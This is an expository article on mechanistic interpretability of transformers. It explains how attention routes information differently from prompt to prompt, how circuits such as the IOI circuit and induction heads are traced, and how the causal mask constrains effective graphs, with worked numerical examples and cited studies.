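# Input-dependent routing by attention, and why transformer circuit graphs change from prompt to prompt

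## Attention heads, circuits and the graphs drawn of them

A transformer is the kind of neural network that underlies nearly all large language models. Training sets its weights, which then stay the same for every prompt. Attention, the mechanism that connects the words of a text to each other, computes those connections anew for each prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a network's weights implement, draw these connections as graphs. Within a graph they look for a circuit, a small part that accounts for one behaviour of the model. Because some of the connections depend on the prompt, a circuit that explains the model's answer to one prompt may not explain its answer to the next.

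### What moves information in a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has fourteen tokens (thirteen words and a comma), and its natural continuation is "Mary". The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, so the computation begins with fourteen vectors, one at each token position.

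Circuit research largely describes the next steps as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) does. The vector at each position is a running total, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. A late layer therefore receives the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added, so a component in layer 1 can affect one in layer 9 directly, whatever the layers between them do. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more probable.

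A layer has two kinds of component. An MLP block (a multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately, so its update for position 10 depends only on the vector at position 10. An attention head takes information from the residual stream at one token, the source token, and adds it to the stream at another, the destination token. The embedding step, the normalisation steps and the final conversion into logits also treat each position separately, so "Mary", at position 2, can affect the prediction at position 14 only through attention heads. Elhage and colleagues make the same point with a model that has no layers. Such a model predicts the next token from the current one alone, so at best it learns which words tend to follow which. On the example prompt, it could use only the word "to".

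Two fixed matrices describe a head. Its QK matrix scores pairs of tokens, and the scores yield the attention pattern, a table of weights with one row for each destination token and one column for each source token. A head "attends to" a source token when the corresponding weight is large. Its OV matrix determines what the head copies from a token it attends to. Where a head attends does not affect how it transforms what it copies. Both matrices depend only on the trained weights, but the attention pattern also depends on the vectors in the residual stream, which differ from prompt to prompt.

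Heads can also build on each other, since later heads read what earlier heads have written to the residual stream. An earlier head can change what a later head copies or where it attends. Elhage and colleagues found a clear case of the second effect in a two-layer model. A previous-token head in the first layer copies some information about each token to the next position. An induction head in the second layer then attends to any position whose preceding token matches the current token, and raises the logit of the token it finds there. Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", with "Dursley" split into "Durs" and "ley", an induction head at the last token attends to the earlier "ley" and promotes it as the next token. The mechanism works even on repeated sequences of random tokens. The positions that the two heads connect depend entirely on where the repetition falls in the text.

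### Circuits and the experiments behind them

Circuits are defined on a graph of the model. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) takes as nodes the terms of a forward pass (one run of the model from input to output), such as heads and embeddings, and as edges the interactions between them. It defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. This definition is more cautious than calling the subgraph "responsible", and it better fits what the experiments can establish. Under it, the circuit depends partly on how researchers draw the graph, select edges and measure success.

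The simplest experiment is ablation, which means switching off a component and observing how the model's output changes. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of that output. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across those prompts, such as which name a head is copying, but keeps what they have in common, such as the fact that the head is copying a name.

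Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run), and stores the outputs of all components. The researcher then runs the clean prompt again, but replaces one component's output with its output from the corrupted run. If the prediction shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Patching does not reveal components that handle both prompts alike, such as those that detect that the text is English. A patching result therefore always concerns the difference between two prompts, and the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find.

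The direction of the swap also matters. Putting corrupted values into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while putting clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. If a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring only one achieves nothing, so a search that only restores will miss both. If either component is enough by itself, corrupting only one has no effect, so a search that only corrupts will miss both. Path patching refines the method by limiting the swap to the connection between two chosen components, which separates direct influence from influence that passes through a third.

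Researchers measure a candidate circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and comparing what remains with the full model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) divides the circuit's score on the task by the model's score, so that 1 means equal performance. It also uses a stricter test, which checks whether the circuit and the model predict the same token. Researchers usually report faithfulness as an average over many prompts. A good average can hide prompts on which the circuit fails, and it doesn't support claims about kinds of prompts that were not in the test set.

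### The circuit for indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John comes from the task that Wang and colleagues studied, indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to supply the indirect object, "Mary", which occurs once, rather than the subject, "John", which occurs twice. The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Over more than 100,000 prompts, the logit of the indirect object exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average and was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

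One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues reported a circuit of 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that does roughly this. They worked backwards from the logits by path patching, using corrupted prompts that contained three unrelated names, but the circuit is easier to follow forwards.

At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write into the residual stream that the token is a repetition and where it occurred earlier. Induction heads at the second "John" write the same information by attending to "went", the token after the first "John", where previous-token heads have already copied "John". At the final "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and copy this information to the final position. The three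 name-mover heads at that position then attend less to "John" and mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary", and copy that name to the output. To check that the name movers copy names in general, the researchers applied each head's OV matrix to the vectors of many different names. The input name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

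Wang and colleagues separated two kinds of information that the S-inhibition heads pass on, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first occurred, and found that the position had the greater effect. The heads therefore largely pass on a pointer to a place in the particular prompt.

The remaining two classes fit the procedure less well. Two negative name movers lower the logit of any name they attend to. The researchers speculated that this hedges the prediction and so limits the loss when the model is wrong. Eight backup name movers take over the copying if the regular ones fail. When the researchers knocked out all three regular name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

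The circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. It did less well on a harder test, in which Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and compared the results. For some sets of heads, the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, which is most of the model's original 3.56. The study also left the MLP blocks in place, although the model could not perform the task without those after the first layer. When the researchers inserted a sentence that repeated "Mary", so that both names were duplicates, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. Discarding the duplicate cannot identify the right name on such a prompt, so the model must have used something else to get about three in four right. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) later examined the circuit on prompts of this type. In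 *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) found that IOI circuits traced for single prompts cluster by prompt structure.

### Three graphs under one name

The IOI circuit contains 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, or 18%. Wang and colleagues put its size at 1.1%. Both figures are correct, but they refer to different graphs. The 1.1% figure counts pairs of a head and a token position, and there are many more of these than heads.

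The *component graph* has one node for each attention head and each MLP block, and an edge wherever one component's output can reach another through the residual stream. It is the same for every prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied models with between 234 and 1,188 such nodes. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) searched a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges. They also point out that the researcher chooses how finely to divide the model, and can use a separate node for every token position.

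That option gives the *position graph*. Each head, previously a single node, becomes one node for each token in the prompt, and edges run between positions wherever a head could move information from a source token to a destination token.

A very small transformer shows the difference. Let it have two layers, each with two heads and one MLP block. Its component graph has six nodes: four heads and two MLP blocks. On a prompt of four tokens the position graph has 24 nodes. Each head can also link every token to itself and to the tokens before it, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 possible links per head and 40 for the four heads together. Longer prompts leave the component graph as it was, while the position graph grows:

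| Tokens in the prompt | Nodes in the component graph | Nodes in the position graph | Possible attention links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 40 |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 60 |
| 8 | 6 | 48 | 144 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 | 2,002,000 |

The position graph depends only on the length of the prompt. Any two four-token prompts have the same 24 nodes and 40 links, even if one is verse and the other is code. The prompts differ in how much each link carries. For example, a head at the fourth token might place 90% of its attention on the second token in one prompt and 90% on the third token in the other.

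The *effective graph* is the position graph with each edge weighted by how much it carries on one particular prompt. Ferrando and Voita (2024) build graphs of this type in *Information Flow Routes*. All edges are present in every forward pass, but only a small portion is likely to matter for a given prediction, so they keep the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold. A head may attend strongly to a token but copy almost nothing from it, so the attention weight alone does not measure an edge's importance. Ferrando and Voita therefore treat the prompt's attention pattern as a constant (known as frozen attention), multiply each weight by the vector that the head copies, and use the product to judge the edge's importance. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* also describe the model's computation on chosen prompts, with more interpretable units in place of the MLP blocks.

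A circuit can be a subgraph of any of the three graphs, and it matters which one a researcher means. Researchers also choose how many prompts to use. Wang and colleagues averaged their measurements over many prompts to get a task circuit, while Franco and colleagues trace a separate prompt circuit for each prompt.

Reversing the two names in the opening clause makes the prompt begin "When John and Mary went to the store". The answer is still "Mary", but "Mary" is now at position 4. If the same name movers supply the answer in both sentences, the circuit in the component graph is unchanged, while in the effective graph the link that delivers the answer has moved from position 2 to position 4. The new word order might also involve other heads, or cause the same heads to respond to different information. The circuit would then have changed in a stronger sense, even though the weights are fixed.

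## How attention sets the connections for each prompt

Swapping the two names at the start of the Mary and John sentence can move the link that carries the answer from position 2 to position 4, even though the model's weights stay the same. This follows from the arithmetic inside a single attention head.

### One head, step by step

Write x_d for the residual-stream vector at the destination token and x_s for the vector at a source token. (A normalisation step usually rescales both before the head reads them. The formulas here leave it out.) The head then works in four steps:

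1. It multiplies x_d by its query weights, W_Q, and each x_s by its key weights, W_K. The dot product of the resulting query and key is the score z_ds. Most models also divide the score by a constant, the square root of the number of dimensions in a query.
2. The softmax function turns the scores for one destination into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the results: A_ds = exp(z_ds) / Σ_j exp(z_dj). All the weights are positive, and they add up to 1.
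3. The head multiplies each x_s by its value weights, W_V, and adds up the resulting values in proportion to the attention weights: r_d = Σ_s A_ds W_V x_s.
4. It multiplies r_d by its output weights, W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at the destination.

The query and key weights matter only through their product, because the score (before the division) equals x_dᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_s. This product is the QK matrix. Steps 3 and 4 likewise depend only on the product W_O W_V, which is the OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues write the whole head, for all tokens at once, as

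h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

where x is a table with one vector per token. The symbol ⊗ indicates that the two factors act on different sides of this table. The attention pattern A mixes vectors from different positions, while the OV matrix transforms each vector separately, so it makes no difference which acts first. Training fixes W_O W_V, while the model recomputes A for every prompt.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) uses the same division to explain how a model recalls information about beliefs. The query carries a pointer and the key of an earlier token carries a matching address, so the head attends to that token. The OV matrix then retrieves the payload stored there. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) shows the attention pattern changing with the input in a transformer trained on multiplication. It plots the attention weights at the "=" sign for different pairs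 of numbers, and the plots for three of the heads are fine checkerboards.

A single QK matrix can contain several unrelated rules. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-layer head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from each line break to the previous one. The same head also links the pieces of long words that the tokenizer has split, and the two parts of a split year, such as "1" and "776". The text determines which of these links appear.

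Because the two matrices are separate, the OV matrix acts only on the source token, and what a head copies from a token cannot depend on the destination. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes errors in one-layer models. If a head attends back to "keep" from both "in" and "at", which helps it complete "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

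The link from s to d carries the vector A_ds W_O W_V x_s. One can measure the link's strength by the length of this vector, which is A_ds times the length of the vector that the OV matrix copies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, compared this measure with the attention weight alone in BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions. On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the tokens that separate paragraphs received very large weights but contributed little, because the heads copied only short vectors from them. The larger the weight, the shorter the copied vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). The heads also copied shorter vectors from common words than from rare ones, although the attention weights showed no relation to word frequency. Length is an imperfect measure, since a long vector has no effect if it points in a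 direction that no later component reads.

### Source tokens compete for attention

Suppose a head links the word "it" to animals by giving each earlier token a score of 3 if it is an animal and 0 otherwise. (A real head would also score "it" against itself.) The prompt "The cat brought toys it", which might continue "had found", has four earlier tokens, and only "cat" is an animal. Since exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, "cat" gets a weight of 20.1 / (20.1 + 3) = 0.87. Replacing "toys" with "mice" adds a second animal, which lowers the weight of "cat" to 20.1 / (20.1 + 20.1 + 2) = 0.48. On "The van brought toys it", which has no animal, each of the four earlier tokens gets a weight of 0.25.

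The score of "cat" is 3 in both of the first two prompts. In the first layer of a model, the vectors at "cat" and "it" would also stay the same from one prompt to the other. But the edge between them loses almost half its weight because of "mice", a token it doesn't connect. The strength of an edge in the effective graph therefore depends on competing tokens as well as the two it connects.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) breaks each attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one from the destination token and one from the source token. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that has an interpretable meaning. The contributions add up exactly to the score, apart from bias and error terms that the method lists separately. But explaining why a head attended to one token may also require knowing why the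 other tokens scored lower. The researchers could look for such effects by hand but had no automatic way to find them.

Softmax weights have to add up to 1, so a head still attends somewhere when no token matches its query. In the prompt without an animal, the head copies an equal mixture of all four tokens. Trained heads often avoid this by placing their attention on a token with a small value vector, so that they add almost nothing to the destination. This token is called an attention sink and is usually the first in the prompt.

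Each token also competes with more tokens for attention in a longer prompt. If "cat" has a score of 3 and every other token a score of 0, its weight is 0.87 among four tokens, 0.17 among 100 and 0.02 among 1,000. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that weights must eventually shrink as the number of tokens grows if scores stay within fixed bounds. If the highest and lowest scores differ by g, no weight among n tokens can exceed exp(g) / n.

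They also measured these differences in Google's Gemma models, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the smaller model, with 2 billion parameters, g averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. At the average value, a head can place at most about 7% of its attention on any one of 4,000 tokens, while at the highest value it can place more than 99%. The theorem therefore allows sharp attention at lengths that matter in practice, but only in heads with a wide range of scores. In heads with a narrower range, adding irrelevant text to the prompt may be enough to weaken an edge.

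Tokens would compete differently if attention used a function other than softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies α-entmax, a family of alternatives that can set weights to exactly zero. With α = 1.5, the scores 0, 3, 0 and 0 would give "cat" a weight of 1. Adding more tokens with a score of 0 would not reduce that weight, but a second animal with a score of 3 would still halve it.

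### How a change in the prompt reaches the output

For small changes in the scores, the derivative of softmax describes the competition:

∂A_ds / ∂z_dj = A_ds (δ_sj − A_dj)

Here δ_sj is 1 if s and j are the same token and 0 otherwise. Raising a token's score therefore increases its weight at a rate of A_ds (1 − A_ds) and lowers all the others. The rate for "cat" is 0.11 when its weight is 0.87, and 0.25 when its weight is 0.48. An edge responds most when its weight is near 0.5. A head that places nearly all its attention on one token barely responds to a small change in the scores. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient-based methods can therefore underestimate the importance of whatever made the head attend there.

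Write u_s for W_O W_V x_s, the vector that the head would copy from s at full attention. The output at the destination is then h_d = Σ_s A_ds u_s. By the product rule, a small change in the input changes this output by

Δh_d = Σ_s A_ds Δu_s + Σ_s ΔA_ds u_s

The first sum is the effect of changing the values while attention stays fixed, and the second is the effect of changing attention while the values stay fixed. Large changes add a third term, in which both change together. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the gradients for values and scores separately to explain how training shapes a head. In the notation used here, their result implies that raising the score of token j moves the output at a rate of A_dj (u_j − h_d), towards what the head copies from j and away from the current average.

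Most of the change in the cat example comes from attention. In "The cat brought toys it", "toys" has a weight of only 0.04. If we hold the attention pattern fixed and replace the value of "toys" with that of "mice", the output contains 4% of the value of "mice" and still 87% of the value of "cat". When the model runs on the new prompt and recomputes its attention, the output contains 48% of each value.

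The same formula shows that some changes in attention have no effect. If the head would copy the same vector from every token it attends to, then u_j equals h_d for each of them, and moving weight between them leaves the output unchanged. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair and report that it occurred across all the inputs and language models in their experiments. In their example, three tokens have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. Removing the score of either of the first two tokens shifts its weight to the other, so the output remains 1. Only removing both scores changes the output, so a search that tests one edge at a time would find no effect from either.

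### Routes through two layers

In a two-layer model, information can travel from one token to another through a third. Let A¹ be the attention pattern of a first-layer head and A² the pattern of a second-layer head. With both patterns fixed, the route through the two heads has the pattern A²A¹, and its OV matrix is the product of the heads' OV matrices. The entry of A²A¹ for destination d and source s is the sum of A²_dm A¹_ms over every intermediate token m. For example, if the first-layer head at token 3 places 0.9 of its attention on token 2, and the second-layer head at token 5 places 0.8 of its attention on token 3, the route from token 2 to token 5 through token 3 has a weight of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

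Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so a deep model has far more pairs than heads. In the two-layer model the researchers analysed, removing all the virtual heads while keeping the attention patterns fixed had little effect on the model's predictions. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

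Elhage and colleagues distinguish three ways an earlier head can affect a later one. In V-composition, the earlier head changes the values that the later head copies, which gives the product A²A¹. In Q-composition it changes the later head's queries, and in K-composition the later head's keys. Changing the queries or keys can alter A² itself, so the product of two fixed patterns doesn't capture these two cases.

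A head's attention scores are high when its queries and keys align in a few directions. Most of what an earlier component writes therefore makes no difference to where a later head attends, and the part that does is the component's signal to that head. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds such directions for features like semantic categories, and calculates how much of a score each one accounts for and how much remains unexplained.

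Luger and colleagues traced a case of K-composition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a text about a trip to Zambia. At the word "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", a head in the middle layers placed 0.87 of its attention on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". It did so because an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written features for Zambia into the residual stream at "a". The later head tends to link a place to one that does not belong with it. The researchers tested this on 185 sentences that each listed five cities and wrongly placed them all in one country. In 98% of them, from the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own.

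When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The source token and everything before it stayed the same, so changing one name at the destination removed most of the edge. The head behaved less regularly on ordinary text than on the test sentences, so the researchers regard the rule about mismatched places as only part of what it does.

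### How the induction route moves

The induction head is the clearest example of one layer's routing setting the next layer's. Because the previous-token head has already copied information from each token to the next, the score that the induction head computes for a source token s includes the term

x_dᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ x_(s−1)

where W_QK² is the QK matrix of the induction head and W_OV¹ is the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If the product of these two matrices gives high values to pairs of identical tokens, the score is high wherever the token before s is the same as the destination token. The earlier head has in effect shifted the keys by one position.

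Suppose each prompt below ends with the word the induction head has to act on. The numbers are token positions, and the arrows point from source to destination.

| Prompt | Link that supplies the matching key | Link of the induction head | Token it promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| red fox blue jay red | red (1) → fox (2) | fox (2) → red (5) | fox |
| blue jay red fox red | red (3) → fox (4) | fox (4) → red (5) | fox |
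| red fox blue jay blue | blue (3) → jay (4) | jay (4) → blue (5) | jay |
| red fox blue jay green | none | red (1) → green (5), as a sink | none |

All four prompts share one position graph. Moving the first "red" from position 1 to position 3 shifts the whole route by two positions, but the answer stays "fox". Changing the last word to "blue" changes both the route and the answer. The previous-token head attends one token back in every row, so its pattern A¹ hardly changes between the prompts, but it copies different content, which is enough to change A². If "red" had occurred twice before, followed once by "fox" and once by "hen", the two matches would compete for attention as "cat" and "mice" did.

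Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, count a head as an induction head if it behaves this way on repeated sequences of random tokens, where having memorised which words usually go together doesn't help. They also argue that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to predict better as it receives more context. Their evidence for this is causal in small models but only correlational in large ones.

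*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) measured how much the first layer contributes to the induction head's scores in six diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. A first-layer head writes information about neighbouring tokens at both the masked position and the source, and the induction head matches the two. This match added between 2.7 and 8.3 to the score of the correct source, while every other contribution stayed below 2.4. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, an extra 2.7 multiplies a token's weight relative to every other token's by about 15, and an extra 8.3 multiplies it by about 4,000.

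A model can also build an induction head through Q-composition, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explains. At the second "red", a duplicate-token head attends to the first "red" and copies its position. The induction head uses that position to form a query for the token after the first "red". The final link is the same as before, from "fox" to the second "red", so we cannot tell which construction a model uses from the induction head's attention pattern alone.

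In large models, attention heads can match tokens on much looser grounds than being identical. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". A graph made with fixed attention patterns had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, but did not show why the heads attended there. From the attention scores, the researchers found that the relevant heads matched names in general and the names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had made the second match possible by carrying information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". When the researchers took a set of heads that contributed heavily to the edge and removed the feature for aunt and uncle names from their keys, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

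Luger and colleagues found a head in the same model that matches words that rhyme. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" because the vowel sounds match. It then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would, so only the matching differs. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues describe another set of induction heads that copy whole words or concepts and work alongside those that copy single tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. A model can thus reproduce a repeated passage by more than one route, and removing one may change the wording of the output but not its meaning.

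### Why MLP blocks create no links

An MLP block also responds differently to different prompts, because the vector at a position determines which of its neurons become active. But it processes each position separately, so its activations never link two tokens. It can affect the links only by changing a vector from which a later head computes a query, key or value. In a model made only of attention heads, fixing the attention patterns makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens, again ignoring normalisation. Fixing the patterns is not enough to make a full transformer linear, because the activation function inside each MLP block is nonlinear.

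## Which connections the causal mask permits

Only attention heads link token positions. In a model that generates text from left to right, the causal mask lets a head at one token attend only to that token and earlier ones. The mask does not depend on the trained weights or the wording of the prompt, so it limits every effective graph in the same way.

### How the mask works

During training, the model predicts the next token at every position of a text at once. If a head at position 5 could attend to position 6, the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict. To prevent this, the model replaces the score z_ds with minus infinity whenever the source s comes after the destination d, before applying the softmax. Since exp(−∞) is 0, later tokens get a weight of exactly 0, and the weights of the permitted tokens still add up to 1. If the model instead set the later tokens' weights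 to 0 after the softmax, their scores would already have lowered all the other weights.

The causal mask permits 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 links per head in a prompt of n tokens. The fourteen-token prompt about Mary and John has 105 possible links per head, compared with 14² = 196 in a model without a causal mask, such as BERT.

The position graph has no cycles in any transformer, since each layer's output feeds only into later layers. But without a causal mask, information could travel from token 3 to token 7 in one layer and back to token 3 in the next. The mask blocks the second step because it stops information from moving to earlier tokens in any layer.

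### Prompts with a shared beginning

If two prompts have the same first t tokens, the vectors at those positions are identical in every layer. The embeddings are the same to begin with. In the first layer, a head at any of these positions computes the same query, compares it with the same keys and copies the same values, because the mask excludes everything after position t. The MLP block processes each position separately, so its outputs are also the same, and the argument repeats for each later layer. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, write this as h_t = f(x_1, …, x_t), meaning that the vector at position t depends only on the first t tokens. Apart from rounding errors, the result is exact, provided that nothing else in the model depends on the length of the whole prompt.

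The effective graphs of two prompts can therefore differ only from the position where their tokens first differ. If "Mary" replaces the second "John" in the example, so that the prompt ends "Mary gave a drink to", the first nine tokens are unchanged. In every head, the 45 links among those positions carry the same vectors in both prompts. Only the 60 links that end at positions 10 to 14 can change.

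Circuits that researchers trace back from the answers to two prompts may still include different links from the shared prefix. Both prompts have the same vectors at the first "Mary" and the first "John", but one answer may draw mainly on "Mary" and the other on "John". In activation patching, swapping a component's output at a position in the shared prefix cannot change the prediction, because the replacement is identical to the original. This is true at "The" in "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

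### Later tokens cannot revise earlier ones

The mask also prevents a model from using later tokens to revise its representation of an earlier one. The vector at "bank" is the same in "The bank was steep and muddy" and "The bank was closed on Sunday". In the first sentence, the model can only work out which meaning applies at "steep" or later, and any computation that depends on the meaning has to read it from those positions.

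When a prompt contains a question and a passage, the causal mask lets the vectors of whichever comes second depend on the first, but not the reverse. Take the passage "Anna is a baker and Tom is a driver" and the question "Who is the driver?" If the question comes first, the vector at "Tom" can already contain the information that the question is about a driver. If the question comes last, its vectors can depend on the passage, but the passage vectors are the same whatever the question is, and heads at later positions have to retrieve the answer from them.

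Ok and Lee measured the effect of prompt order with 21 causally masked models, of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice reading questions. With the passage first, then the question and the answer options, the models got 69.3% right. With the passage last, they got 54.5%, about the same as with no passage. The final position could attend to the passage in both orders, but when the passage came last, the model had computed the vectors of the options without it.

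Intervention experiments support this explanation. Ok and Lee took the options' vectors from a run with the passage first and patched them into a run with the passage last, which raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. Each change closed only part of the 14.7-point gap between the two orders. Blocking all attention from the options to the passage when the passage came first reduced accuracy to 42.5%. This is well below the 54.5% accuracy with the passage last, so the blocking probably disrupted the models in other ways too.

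The models might also be less used to seeing the passage last. Ok and Lee gave them up to five worked examples in that order, but accuracy rose by only 3.1 points. Models without a causal mask had little or no gap. For the BERT-type models, this is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ok and Lee liken their results to those of small models that answered almost at random. Dream, a diffusion language model that solves the task, is a better comparison, and its gap was close to zero.

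Putting the question after the passages also worked better on questions without answer options. When the researchers gave models one relevant passage and four distracting ones, this order raised the score for overlap with the correct answer by 15.1 points out of 100, compared with putting the question first. Putting the question first lets passage tokens attend to it, but the causal mask only determines which connections are possible, and the models evidently made too little use of these.

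A masked model can reinterpret earlier text only at later positions. One way to supply these is to repeat the prompt. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) explains that every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy, so the model can use context from both sides. *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only selected tokens, which takes 59% as much memory for stored keys and values as full repetition. In theory, enough extra positions can completely make up for the mask. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adapts an earlier result to prove that, for any unmasked transformer with L layers, some masked transformer computes the same final vectors for a text of N tokens if L(N − 1) padding tokens follow the text. Each block of N positions recomputes one layer of the original. With 14 tokens and 12 layers, this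 requires 156 padding tokens.

Reasoning text that a model generates before its answer also adds later positions. It reduced the accuracy gap between the two orders from 14.7 to 7.5 points in Ok and Lee's experiments, and from 11.8 to 2.0 points in Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The first reduction is hard to interpret because the researchers scored the answers differently and accuracy was lower in both orders.

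Prompts made up of several examples show the same asymmetry. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 lists of worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new country. They ablated all links except those within each example and from the examples to the final position. On two of five tasks, accuracy fell below 60% of the full model's. With ten examples, restoring the links from earlier examples to later ones brought it back to at least 90%. The model thus interprets each example using those before it, except the first, which has none before it.

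### Counting the routes to the last position

Information from position i can take many routes to the last position, n, where the model makes its prediction. In each layer, it can stay at its current position in the residual stream or move to any later position.

With L attention layers, a route from position i to position n has to cover n − i positions in L moves, some of which may be zero. The number of ways to divide n − i steps among L layers is the binomial coefficient C(n − i + L − 1, L − 1). For n = 10 and L = 3, position 1 has C(11, 2) = 55 routes. Position 9 has C(3, 2) = 3, because its single step can happen in any of the three layers. Position 10 has one route, which stays at position 10 in every layer. With twelve layers, position 1 has 167,960 routes and position 9 has only 12. Several heads per layer would multiply these numbers further.

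But the number of routes does not measure influence. A route's weight is the product of the attention weights along it, so 55 weak routes can matter less than one strong one. Suppose every head attends equally to all the tokens the mask permits, so that each gets a weight of 1/d at destination d. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) shows that untrained transformers come close to this, because random queries and keys produce scores near zero. The table shows the total weight of all routes from each position, first for attention alone and then for a model in which each layer keeps 90% of the vector already at a position and takes 10% from attention.

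| Starting position | Routes to position 10 | Share of weight, attention alone | Share of weight, 90% kept in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 50.6% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 21 | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 75.4% |

Both cases have the same routes, but position 10 goes from the least influential in the first to the most influential in the second. Even in the first case, the number of routes is a poor guide to influence. Position 1 has about 18 times as many routes as position 9 but about 150 times as much weight.

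Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that a sum of this kind is an upper limit on how much a small change at an input token can change the final vector. The true effect may be much smaller, because OV matrices can discard what a head reads and contributions from different routes can cancel. The proof also treats attention weights as independent of the input, so it leaves out the effect a token has by changing where heads attend, which was most of the effect in the "cat" and "mice" example.

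They also report a failure that is consistent with there being many routes from the start of a prompt and few from the end. Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024, had to copy a single 0 from a long row of 1s. It did much better when the 0 came first than when it came last. With the 0 last, it began to answer "1" when the row reached about 300 digits.

### Position bias from the mask

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of the first case in the table. They consider a network with one attention head per layer and no MLP blocks, residual connections or position encodings. They also assume that the query and key weights and the products of the value matrices stay within fixed bounds. The scores are then bounded, so every permitted attention weight is at least some positive number ε.

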